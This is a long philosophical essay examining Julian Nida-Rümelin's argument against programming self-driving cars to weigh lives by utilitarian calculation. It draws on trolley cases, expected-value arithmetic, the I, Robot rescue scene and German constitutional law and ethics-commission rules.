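# Julian Nida-Rümelin on self-driving cars and the limits of utilitarian algorithms

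## How a self-driving car could be programmed to weigh lives

Julian Nida-Rümelin (born 1954) is a German philosopher who taught philosophy and political theory at the University of Munich and served as Germany's state minister for culture and the media in 2001 and 2002. In much of his work, he criticizes consequentialism, the view that an act is right only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. He has applied this criticism to self-driving cars and holds that nobody may program a car to choose between people by adding up the value of their lives.

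Nida-Rümelin criticized consequentialism long before he wrote about self-driving cars, in *Kritik des Konsequentialismus* ("Critique of Consequentialism", 1993). Two decades later, in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) asked who should answer for the accidents of driverless cars. *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (Hevelke, 2016), a German paper from the same collaboration, addressed the narrower question of how such a car should behave once it can no longer avoid a collision. In June 2017 Nida-Rümelin gave a talk to the German Ethics Council, which published the transcript (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2017). An article for a newspaper supplement followed that October and is available in English as Serviceplan's *Digital Humanism*. The fullest statement for general readers is *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018), the book he wrote with the film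 theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld. It is available in an open-access English translation, *Digital Humanism* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, 2022), and a Spanish edition, *Humanismo digital* (2026). Most chapters start from a science fiction film, and the book's argument about traffic uses the example of a drowning detective from one of them.

### From the trolley to the crash algorithm

The cases used in the argument about cars come from an older puzzle. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. In Foot's second case, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save the five only by framing an innocent person and having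 that person executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most of us are appalled at the idea that the judge should frame the innocent person.

Foot bases her explanation on the distinction between negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so only negative duties apply, and he should do the least injury he can. The judge, however, would have to injure one person to help others.

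The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson found a gap in this. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) imagined that the driver has fainted and a bystander is standing next to a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody but lets five people die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must leave the switch alone, yet Thomson thought it clear that the bystander may throw it. But a surgeon may not cut up one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs, although the numbers are the same. Thomson gave the name "trolley problem" to the question of why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not. She doubted that it is enough to answer that the surgeon needs the visitor's body, while the bystander could save the five even if the man on the side track vanished. If the side track looped back towards the five, so that only the man's body stopped the trolley, she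 thought the bystander could still turn it.

For decades this thought experiment was a seminar exercise. It later spread far beyond philosophy, and Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 10*, called it a runaway meme. Driverless cars gave it a practical use. According to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, a human driver in an emergency has hardly any time to think and will often act by reflex, so there is seldom a considered choice to assess. A driverless car, however, needs a crash algorithm, which determines how it behaves when a collision is unavoidable. The lawyer Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) wrote in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that such algorithms for the first time allow people to regulate the course of a dilemma accident in advance. Keeling (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, used the term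 "moral design problem" for the question of how manufacturers should program cars to allocate harm between people. In 2018 the journal *Nature* published the Moral Machine experiment, a large online survey of what people want cars to do in such cases, and Science Media Center Germany collected expert reactions to it in *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*

Trolley cases are an imperfect model for self-driving cars because they stipulate who will die. Foot remarked that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold on the tunnel wall and survive. A car's software can only estimate how likely a pedestrian is to jump aside, or how badly an impact at a given speed would injure a passenger, so any rule for weighing lives on the road must also account for probabilities.

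### Who decides, and when

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that nobody decides how the car behaves in the moment before a crash, because people already decided this when they settled its programming. That process can be long, and it involves the legislators who write the rules, the manufacturer who implements them and finally the individual programmer. They have months to decide, rather than a driver's split second, and they do not know who will be standing in the road.

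It follows, in their view, that the car executes rules and is not a moral agent. In the book, they distinguish software that applies a moral theory to particular situations from software that imitates human judgments of good and bad, and deny that either kind turns the car's movements into actions. For Nida-Rümelin, an agent has intentions and can weigh reasons for and against what it does. He told the Deutscher Ethikrat that he doubts software will ever do this, though he does not rule it out on principle.

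Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that even when a system learns, people select the training examples, settle what counts as the right answer in each, and decide when the program has learned enough. This describes a system trained on labelled examples well. It is less exact for one that learns by trial and error in a simulator, where the car may learn a manoeuvre that no engineer considered. It is then harder to say that anyone decided on that manoeuvre, but someone still chose what the training would reward, and the developers are still responsible for releasing a car that makes it.

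In the talk, Nida-Rümelin illustrates the point about responsibility with the example of learning to drive. A learner who wants to turn right has to make separate decisions about the mirror, the clutch and the wheel, while an experienced driver just decides to turn right and does the rest automatically. Nobody thinks the experienced driver is less responsible for the turn. Nida-Rümelin treats robots as a further step in this automation, so responsibility stays with the people who make and use them. He sees no need to hold the machine responsible as well.

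Moving the decision from the driver to the software also changes what sort of decision it is. A driver who steers into an abyss to save three children ahead chooses to give up his own life. Programming a car to do the same raises the public question of whether we want this as a general rule. Nida-Rümelin calls the difference categorical. I think this is the more important half of the argument, because the premise that cars cannot act establishes whom to address but isn't really needed for the case against weighing lives. If weighing lives is wrong, it would also be wrong for a car that could act.

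### Digital Utilitarianism

Suppose the programmers of a crash algorithm want it to produce the best results. That aim is consequentialist, but consequentialism leaves open what makes a result good. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that measures results by the sum of human welfare. In deontological morality, by contrast, rights and duties limit what anyone may do for the sake of good results. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin describe the consequentialist as someone who tries to reduce all duties, rights and principles to a single instruction to maximise the good.

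A single instruction is just what a programmer can use. In the sixth chapter of their book, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld set out the recipe and name it "Digital Utilitarianism". It has three steps:

1. Choose a value function, which assigns a number v(o) to every possible outcome o.
2. Choose a probability function, which gives the probability p(o | a) of each outcome if the system takes option a.
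3. For each option, multiply the value of every outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the option's expected value, EV(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o). The system takes the option with the highest one.

A self-driving car could be programmed with a simple harm-minimising rule, a crash algorithm that picks the manoeuvre with the lowest expected number and severity of injuries. For example, braking in lane might carry a 30% chance of killing each of two pedestrians, and swerving a 50% chance of killing the one passenger. If every death counts as −1, braking has an expected value of −0.6 and swerving −0.5, so the car swerves.

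The engineer adjusts two settings, the values and the probabilities, which the book calls "setscrews", and the rest is arithmetic. This is attractive because it puts all the hard questions about what matters into one function and all the hard questions about what will happen into the other. Calling the method utilitarian is a little loose, however. An engineer could just as well enter repair costs as values, and the method is utilitarian only if the value function adds up welfare.

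One reason to multiply values by probabilities and add the results, rather than, say, avoid the worst possible outcome, is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 (Nida-Rümelin credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey with an earlier version). The theorem applies to a person's preferences between options, including gambles, if those preferences meet some modest-looking conditions. The person can compare any two options. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Between two gambles on the same pair of outcomes, the person prefers the one that makes the better outcome more likely. With two further conditions that the book's short note leaves out, the theorem guarantees a value function such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected value.

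The number for each outcome depends on which gambles a person would accept. "Nobody hurt" counts as 1 and "a death" as 0. If someone is indifferent between a certain broken leg and a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and a 999 in 1,000 chance of no injury, the broken leg gets 0.999.

The theorem supports the recipe by showing that coherent preferences can always take this form. It gives utilitarianism much less support, because the numbers represent what a person prefers, whatever the reason. Someone who cares about keeping promises has a value function just as a utilitarian does. Nida-Rümelin therefore accepts the theorem as an account of coherence but rejects the step from there to judging acts by their consequences alone.

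One of the omitted conditions, continuity, requires roughly that however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth taking for some gain. A person who gives one consideration absolute priority over another violates this condition, so no ordinary value function can represent their preferences.

### The rescue in *I, Robot*

The book's main illustration comes from the film *I, Robot* (2004). Two cars are sinking in a river, with the detective Spooner trapped in one and a girl, Sarah, in the other. A robot pulls Spooner out, although he shouts at it to save the girl, and she drowns. Spooner later explains that the robot had put his chance of survival at 45% and hers at 11%, which made him "the logical choice". This phrase is the chapter's title in the German edition.

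This calculation assumes that the robot can reach only one car, that the percentages are the chances of survival after a rescue, and that whoever stays behind dies. If m is the value of the man's survival and g is the value of the girl's, rescuing the man has an expected value of 0.45 × m and rescuing the girl has an expected value of 0.11 × g. If the two lives count equally, the robot rescues the man, because that saves an expected 0.45 lives rather than 0.11. It rescues the girl only if 0.11 × g is greater than 0.45 × m, which means that g must be more than 0.45/0.11, or about 4.1, times m.

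| Value of the girl's life (man's = 1) | Expected value of rescuing the man | Expected value of rescuing the girl | Robot rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.11 | the man |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.44 | the man |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | the girl |

An engineer who dislikes this result can keep the values equal and look for better data, but the result would change only if the girl's chance turned out to be higher than the man's. The engineer can also change the values. Counting years of life instead of lives would give a child more weight, but not enough in this case. If the man had 40 years ahead of him, the girl would need about 164.

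Spooner complains that "11% is more than enough" and that a human being would have known it. He seems to mean that a child with any real chance comes first, though he could also be read as demanding a ratio above 4.1. No fixed ratio gives the child that absolute priority. If the man's chance were 90% and the girl's 1%, her life would have to count for more than 90 times his, and the required ratio grows without limit as her chance shrinks. Continuity rules out this kind of priority.

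The calculation also leaves out Spooner's shouted request. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld hold elsewhere in the book that a request is itself a reason to act, whether or not granting it benefits anyone. A consequentialist could try to assign value to granting requests, but this would make the value function more complicated.

The scene is weaker evidence against weighing lives than it looks. Unlike a car that swerves into a bystander, the robot injures nobody. It can help only one of two people who need it, so in Foot's terms one positive duty conflicts with another. Foot thought it right to give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the dose instead of to one who needs all of it. Many people would accept a rescuer who goes to the person with the best chance of being saved.

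Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject every such ratio. If they are right, an engineer who raises the girl's value to 5 makes the same mistake as one who leaves it at 1. They write that a criterion that judges a decision solely by its consequences is unacceptable, whether the value function measures welfare, economic return or the preservation of nature. They argue that it conflicts with what they call the principle of non-comparability, which says that one person's life or rights may not be offset against benefits to others.

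## Why one life may not be offset against another

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld spread their case against optimising cars over several chapters. Set out in order, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A crash algorithm that optimises puts a value on what happens to each person and adds up the values.
2. Adding up the values offsets one person's life against benefits to others.
3. A humane legal and moral order forbids anyone to do this.
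4. So nobody may program a car with a crash algorithm that optimises.

Premises 1 and 2 are mostly arithmetic. Suppose a death counts as −1 and a serious injury as −0.06. Seventeen serious injuries add up to −1.02, so a car using these values will kill one person if that is the only way to prevent them. An engineer can make injuries count for less, but even at −0.01 each, 101 injuries outweigh a death. As long as an injury counts for something, enough injuries outweigh a life. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld list this trade, one life against 17 injuries, among the calculations that nobody may make.

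Premise 3 is the principle of non-comparability. The name is misleading, because if nobody could compare a death with a broken arm, there would be no reason to program a car to break an arm rather than kill someone. The English version of the 2017 newspaper article, Serviceplan's *Digital Humanism*, uses "non-offsettability", which is closer to what the examples support. We can compare what two people stand to lose, but we may not treat a gain for one of them as making up for the other's loss.

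### The four cases and the separateness of persons

The book's sixth chapter supports the principle with four cases. Doctors must do everything they can for a badly injured young motorcyclist, even if his death would provide healthy organs for several other patients. A judge may not convict a defendant he believes is innocent, even if the verdict would deter many crimes. Nobody may take something from its owner and give it to a poorer person, however much more the poorer person would gain. Nobody has a right to share someone's home against the owner's will, even if the owner would lose little and the newcomer would gain a great deal.

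The first two cases are much stronger than the others. States tax the rich to support the poor, and few people who condemn theft object to that, so the ban on taking property seems to bind private people more than legislators. Legislators also write the rules for cars, so the argument has to rest on life and liberty.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld see the same principle behind all four cases, which the American philosopher John Rawls called the separateness of persons. Someone who takes up a degree while still working accepts two hard years for a better life afterwards. This is a sensible trade because the same person bears the hardship and gets the benefit. Utilitarianism allows the same trade between different people, as if they were one person with one life. But each person lives only their own life, so the one who loses gets nothing back. People may still give things up for each other,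 and often should, but they then do so out of solidarity, friendship or justice, whether or not total well-being increases.

### Rights, cooperation and integrity

In his talk to the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), printed in its *Autonome Systeme* (2017), Nida-Rümelin argued more broadly that an optimising calculation leaves out individual rights, cooperation and integrity.

If someone has a right to do something, others may not normally interfere, even where interfering would raise the sum of welfare. Nida-Rümelin (1993) had already formalized this idea in *Kritik des Konsequentialismus*, using a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. The theorem concerns rules that combine each person's ranking of outcomes into one ranking for the group. Such a rule should meet two modest conditions. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group ranking must agree.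 And each person alone must decide how the group ranks at least one pair of outcomes, such as whether that person sleeps on their back or their front. Sen proved that no rule can meet both conditions for all possible preferences.

Sen's own example was a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which a prude, a libertine, or nobody may read. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to the libertine. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. Each person's preference settles the choice between reading it and nobody reading it, so the group ranks "nobody" above "the prude" and "the libertine" above "nobody". But both people prefer "the prude" to "the libertine", which makes the group ranking circular and leaves no best option.

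Nida-Rümelin regards the theorem as an especially elegant refutation of consequentialism, but this conclusion seems hasty. The proof assumes that an acceptable value function follows unanimous preferences, and a consequentialist who ranks respect for rights above preferences can reject that assumption. The theorem also has limited bearing on a crash, because the people in danger are unlikely to be unanimous about whom the car should hit.

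The argument from cooperation starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so two people who optimise separately get 1 each instead of 3. In an essay on economic rationality, Nida-Rümelin calls it paradoxical that refinements of decision theory undermined the model of optimising consequences in this way. He told the Deutscher Ethikrat that people who cooperate take part in a joint practice and expect others to do so too, knowing that they could not achieve the result if each optimised alone.

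A utilitarian should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because she adds up both players' payoffs. Cooperating produces a total of 6 instead of 5 if the other person cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the other person doesn't. But utilitarians can still end up with a worse outcome in a different game. Suppose a project yields a total of 10 if both join, 0 if only one does, and 6 if neither does. If each expects the other to stay out, each maximises the total by staying out, and they get 6 instead of 10. In the 1993 book, Nida-Rümelin grants that cooperation and a strict consequentialist ethics are compatible in the static case, within limits, and then turns to a dynamic version of the problem.

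Nida-Rümelin uses the example of a mountain hike to show what he thinks consequentialism leaves out. A group of experienced hikers agrees in advance that Karl will decide for everyone if the weather turns dangerous. When it does, Karl wants the group to abseil down a steep slope, but Peter is convinced that a slow descent on the north side is much safer. The others would never leave Peter behind, so he could get his way by refusing to move. He might be right to do that, or even have a duty to, if the group had made no agreement. Because it did, he needs a special justification, such as certainty that Karl's route will kill them all. A consequentialist can count the effects of breaking the agreement, but cannot treat the agreement itself as a reason to follow Karl.

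This applies to cars too, since traffic is also a joint practice. Pedestrians on a pavement rely on cars staying on the road. A car that mounts the pavement whenever it predicts a better outcome acts as Peter would if he refused to move whenever he thought he knew better.

Integrity, the last item on the list, comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. One of his examples is George, a pacifist chemist who badly needs a job. A chemical warfare laboratory offers him one, and he knows that someone else will do the work if he declines. If only consequences matter, he should accept despite his convictions. Nida-Rümelin generalises the point to any value function that is the same for everyone, whatever it measures. Someone whose only motive is to maximise it must sooner or later give up any friendship, project or conviction that conflicts with it. He adds that deontological theories have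 the same fault if they allow only one right act in every situation.

This is a good reason for people not to live as optimisers, but it is hard to see how it counts against an optimising car, which has no friendships or convictions to give up. For crash algorithms, the argument from rights matters most.

### Genuine moral dilemmas

In a genuine moral dilemma, every available option is wrong, and the obligation that the agent fails to meet stays in force. In some other moral conflicts, one duty cancels another. If a parent has promised to take one daughter to the cinema but learns that the other has a high fever, the duty to take the sick child to the doctor cancels the promise.

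In the talk, Nida-Rümelin uses the example of William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard tells a mother to give up one of her two children or he will take both. She cannot sacrifice one child, even to save the other, and she cannot accept that both die. On a utilitarian calculation, if each child's death counts as −1, giving up either child scores −1 and refusing scores −2, so she should give up one and may toss a coin to decide which. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reply that the situation is too serious to leave to chance.

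Nida-Rümelin said that he had long resisted the idea of genuine dilemmas. His early consequentialism helps to explain this. In *Structural rationality in game theory* (Nida-Rümelin, 1998), he recalled that he became a consequentialist soon after he began to think about such questions, because a critical mind does not accept a duty merely on the basis of some general principle. For a consequentialist, the worst case is a tie between two options. Even people who reject consequentialism tend to think that one of the available options must be acceptable. He told the Deutscher Ethikrat that this view cannot be made to work. He called the full argument a long story and used Sophie's case to illustrate the point instead.

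The case may prove a little less than he wants. He also said that nobody would ever reproach Sophie, which fits poorly with the claim that she does wrong. A critic could say that she does nothing wrong and that her guilt shows how much she has lost. Either reading is enough to object to a crash algorithm, because the child she gives up had a claim on her that the better overall outcome doesn't cancel.

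Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld go further and take dilemmas as a sign that moral deliberation isn't computable, since a computer always produces an unambiguous result. This doesn't follow, because a program could mark every option as wrong and still carry out one of them. Sophie, too, can do only one thing in the end, and the program would differ from her only in not feeling guilty.

### The driver's own sacrifice

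The separateness of persons explains why Nida-Rümelin distinguishes a driver who steers into an abyss to save three children from software that makes every car do the same in that situation. In both cases one person dies and three live. But the driver sacrifices his own life, which only he is entitled to do, whereas a manufacturer that programs the manoeuvre decides to sacrifice the passenger's.

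An owner who switched on a self-sacrifice setting would again be deciding for himself, but not for a child on the back seat. Software that always protects the passenger also imposes death on the three children, who didn't agree to it either. So we cannot treat a programmed sacrifice as a heroic one, but it doesn't follow that the software should put passengers first.

### Whether numbers count among people already in danger

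In the sixth chapter's cases, others can benefit only if someone infringes a person's right to their life, liberty or possessions. Many crashes are different. If the brakes fail with five people on one side and one on the other, somebody will die whatever the car does, and saving the others doesn't require using the victim's body.

Foot's tram driver is in this position. Tafani (2019), in *Dilemmata der Maschinen*, points out that Foot decides by the amount of harm only in such conflicts between negative duties. Someone can therefore agree with every verdict in the sixth chapter and still want the car to hit one person instead of five.

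Thomson had held that a bystander may turn the trolley, but she changed her mind in 2008. She argued that a bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself would not have to do so, and that he therefore may not force a stranger to make a sacrifice he would not make himself. This brings her close to Nida-Rümelin's contrast between the driver and the software.

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the American philosopher John Taurek denied that five deaths are worse than one merely because there are more of them. In Foot's case of the scarce drug, he would toss a coin between saving the one patient and saving the five, so that everyone has an equal chance. He reasoned that none of the five would lose more than the one would, and that nobody suffers five deaths. This view takes the separateness of persons to its extreme. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld need a similar principle because they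 hold that the right to life cannot be traded against other lives, and the four cases alone don't establish this for crashes.

We can take the number of people into account without adding up their losses. Suppose one person is in danger on the left and one on the right, and we flip a fair coin to decide whom to save. Now a second person appears on the left. If we still flip the coin, her life has made no difference to what we do. To give her life the same weight as the others, we should match one person on the left with the one on the right and save the left, where one person remains unmatched. The philosopher Frances Kamm has developed an argument of this kind. By this reasoning, the car should hit one person instead of five, but 17 injuries could never outweigh a life, because no single injury matches a death.

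Nida-Rümelin could reply that matching one life with another is itself offsetting, and that the one person still dies because the others outnumber them. But he would then have to say the same about a lifeboat crew that heads for the larger group, which is hard to believe. Premise 3 is convincing for people whom nobody has endangered yet, but applying it to people already in danger requires Taurek's much more controversial view.

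### Rights inside the value function

If a consequentialist engineer builds rights into the value function by attaching a large penalty R to every violation, the function can still favor violating one person's rights to protect those of others. Suppose a judge can prevent two colleagues from each framing an innocent person only by framing an innocent person himself. Framing one scores −R and refusing scores −2R, so under this function he should frame the innocent person, however large R is.

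The engineer can then count only the violations that the judge himself commits now. This gives the right answer, and with enough such adjustments a value function can reproduce almost any moral verdict. Nida-Rümelin would reply that this doesn't correctly explain why the verdict is right. He imagines someone who learns that the person he made a promise to would be better off if he broke it. A consequentialist may object that breaking it would reduce trust between them or make her suspicious of everyone, so suppose that they will never meet again and that she won't become suspicious. In some such cases breaking the promise still seems wrong, though no bad effects remain to explain why. His essay in Protosoziologie's *Rationalität I* (1994) gives a similar example, in which an official must refuse a bribe even if taking it would make everyone better off. Even weighing the consequences may be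 a breach of duty.

Nida-Rümelin (2004) wrote in the preface to a collection of essays that deontological action fits into rational choice theory if we understand the theory as an account of coherence and not of consequences. One of the essays is called "Why Rational Deontological Action Optimizes Subjective Value". On this reading, the numbers assigned to a principled person's options describe what the person does but don't justify it.

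This is a good answer to the utilitarian, but it weakens premise 1. If a principled person also maximises a value function, maximising cannot be what is wrong with a crash algorithm. An engineer could forbid a car ever to mount the pavement and let it optimise among the remaining manoeuvres, for instance by stopping in the shortest distance. That car would optimise without offsetting anyone's life. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accept optimisation within humane limits when they write about the economy, and the argument about cars needs the same qualification. The argument applies only to algorithms that add up what happens to different people.

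### What the car should do instead

A car that doesn't minimise harm still follows some rule. Take a car that cannot stop in time and can hit either one person or five:

| Rule | The one survives | Each of the five survives | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-minimising rule | never | always | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 3 |
| Lottery weighted by numbers | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 | about 1.7 |
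| Brake in lane | if the five are ahead | if the one is ahead | 5 or 1 |

Nida-Rümelin's principle rules out the harm-minimising rule, and probably the weighted lottery, since that also takes the number of people into account. It doesn't settle whether the car should toss a coin or brake in lane. Braking has the advantage of requiring no information about who is ahead. But a manufacturer who chooses it because it kills the fewest people on average is still optimising, just at an earlier stage.

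The motorcyclist's doctors can respect the principle by treating their patient, and the judge can respect it by acquitting the defendant. When a car is about to crash, there is no such option, so a principle that only forbids things doesn't determine what the car should do.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accept this to some extent. They hold that we must accept moral dilemmas if we want a humane order, and that settling such questions once and for all is incompatible with a democratic constitution. In the talk, Nida-Rümelin wanted drivers to stay responsible in confusing situations for the time being. This is a reasonable policy for a car with a driver, but in a car without one the engineers settle the question anyway, even if only by leaving a default in place.

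### The detective and the girl

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld agree with the detective in *I, Robot* that human beings do not optimise. The detective wanted the robot to save the girl, although her chance of survival was much lower than his. Yet in the same chapter they reject weighing the life expectancy of accident victims by their age. If the girl should be saved first because she is a child, that looks like weighing by age.

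By shouting to the robot, he gives up his own claim to rescue, much as the driver who steers into the abyss does, so a robot that obeyed him would not have offset his life against hers. But this reasoning doesn't apply to his later complaint that 11% was enough, which suggests that a rescuer who had heard no shout should also have gone to the girl.

Alternatively, the book may agree with him only about how to decide. It describes the robot's situation as a dilemma in which neither rescue is simply right. The 1994 essay in Protosoziologie bases the rescue of a drowning person on the principle of helping people in need, which does not determine whom to help first. This reading makes the position consistent, but the scene then doesn't show that the robot saved the wrong person.

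Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that people in emergencies act on moral intuition, and intuition often favours the young. Tafani reports that participants in the Moral Machine experiment, who made almost 40 million decisions, clearly preferred to spare children over old people. They also favoured business people over the homeless and athletes over the overweight. Anyone who trusts the detective's intuition about the girl has to explain why we should reject the preferences for business people and athletes. A ban on ranking people by their characteristics would be a reason to reject them, but it would also forbid the robot to prefer the girl on the grounds that she is a child.

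## Human dignity and German law on self-driving cars

German law forbids a self-driving car to spare the girl because she is a child. Lawyers disagree about whether the car may spare five people because of their number. Much of the dispute concerns a 2006 judgment about hijacked airliners, a case that Nida-Rümelin also uses.

### The judgment on hijacked airliners

Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes human dignity inviolable and requires all state authority to respect and protect it. Article 2 guarantees the right to life, which parliament may limit by statute, for instance to let the police shoot a hostage-taker. Parliament cannot limit dignity, so a statute that allows the state to kill must still respect the dignity of the people killed.

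In January 2003 an armed man in a small aircraft circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed safely. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if they had to assume that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. They first had to try to warn and divert it, and only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the section, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

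In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the section void for two reasons. First, the federal parliament had no power to pass it, because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in disaster relief. This alone would have been enough to void it. The second reason, human dignity, applies only if innocent people are on board.

The court started from the rule that the state may not turn a person into a mere object. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane can do nothing about the hijackers or the order to shoot. If the state shoots down the plane to protect people on the ground, it treats those on board as objects of its rescue operation and denies them the value that every human being has. The court added that the minister would have to decide quickly and on poor information. A pilots' association had told it that people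 can usually only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end.

The judges also rejected the main arguments in the section's defence:

- **Passengers consent to the risk when they board.** The court called this an "entirely preposterous fiction".
- **They will die anyway.** A life has the same protection however little of it remains, and the prediction may be wrong.
- **They have become part of the weapon.** This treats the victims as things.
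- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** It must, but only by constitutional means, and it owes the passengers protection too.

Human dignity does not bar the state from shooting down a plane that carries only the attackers. They could turn back at any time, and the state treats them as responsible people by making them bear the consequences of their own actions.

The court did not decide whether someone who gave or carried out such an order anyway would be guilty of a crime, or whether people might have to sacrifice their lives if an attack aimed to destroy the state itself. It also limited its ruling to operations outside war.

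The court wrote that the state would kill the passengers "as a means to save others". But unlike Thomson's surgeon, who needs the visitor's body, the state doesn't need the passengers, since shooting down the plane would save others just as well if it were empty. So the ban covers deaths that are only a side effect of saving others, which makes it more relevant to a swerving car than the court's phrase suggests.

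### How Nida-Rümelin uses the case

Nida-Rümelin uses the hijacked airliner as one of his cases in his 2017 newspaper article. The ninth chapter of his book with Weidenfeld appeals more generally to human dignity, Immanuel Kant's ban on treating people merely as means, and democratic constitutions, without mentioning Article 1 or the judgment.

The airliner is a harder test of his principle than the motorcyclist whose organs could save other patients. Suppose 100 people are on board and 1,000 are in the building. If the state shoots the plane down, 100 people die, and if it doesn't, all 1,100 die. The motorcyclist might recover, but here nobody seems to gain from the state's restraint. Anyone who accepts the judgment in this case accepts a very strong ban on offsetting lives.

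The judges could reply, in part, that nobody knows in time that the passengers are doomed. They noted that on 11 September the fourth plane crashed short of its target, possibly because passengers had intervened. But uncertainty cannot be their whole argument, because they also held that the ban applies to people who really are about to die.

The book appeals to democratic constitutions in general, so its argument extends beyond Germany, but it has less legal support there. Austria's constitution contains no general guarantee of human dignity, and the European Convention on Human Rights does not expressly guarantee it. Courts in other democracies could therefore allow some weighing of lives without abandoning their constitutions. Nida-Rümelin may still be right that they shouldn't, but he needs the moral argument to show it.

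### The Ethics Commission's rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Nida-Rümelin spoke to the commission as an outside expert in January 2017, on dilemmas among other topics, and broadly welcomed the report it published that June (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017).

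Part of the report closely resembles Nida-Rümelin's argument about the driver who steers into an abyss to save children. The Commission used almost the same example and concluded that if programmers made such decisions, even correctly, people would no longer be autonomous in matters of life and death.

Rule 8 of the report applies this to genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. Such choices depend on the particular situation, including how the people in it behave, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. The Commission added that, under criminal law, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court can take the special circumstances into account afterwards, but its verdict cannot simply become a rule for programmers.

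The distinction between unlawful and culpable comes from an older German counterpart to the trolley problem. In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon from a crowded passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official should be excused. As von Ungern-Sternberg explains, he was really defending doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" programme and who said they had selected some patients for death to save many others. German lawyers have largely accepted that such an excuse can exist, but probably most would apply it only if the victims were already in the same danger as the people saved. They would not excuse the official, because the workers on the siding were safe until he threw the switch.

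Rule 9 concerns accidents that the car can no longer avoid, and it has four parts:

1. Programmers may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
2. They may not offset victims against one another.
3. General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable".
4. People who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who don't.

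The second and third parts are hard to combine. Suppose a car can hit either five cyclists or one. A car programmed to injure as few people as possible hits the one, and this looks like offsetting her against the five.

The Commission tried to explain the difference in its commentary. It accepted the airliner judgment but argued that a programmer, unlike the person at the railway switch, does not yet know who the victims will be. A program that minimises the number of victims could be compatible with Article 1 if it reduces every road user's risk equally. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest.

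In the next paragraph, however, it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classed every killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong. It added that if several lives are already in immediate danger, it may be reasonable to demand the manoeuvre that kills the fewest people. The members could not agree on this and recommended further study.

One way to make the rules consistent is to read "general programming" as covering only measures such as driving slowly near schools and braking early, which reduce injuries without singling anybody out. But the commentary expressly includes the aim of minimizing the number of people injured or killed, which goes beyond careful driving.

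Alternatively, the program could be permissible even though each death it causes is still a wrong. The Commission compared collision-avoidance systems to airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, this is a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it took all reasonable precautions. The comparison is weak in the case of the cyclists because the car hits the one cyclist while working as its makers intended, whereas the airbag kills because it malfunctions.

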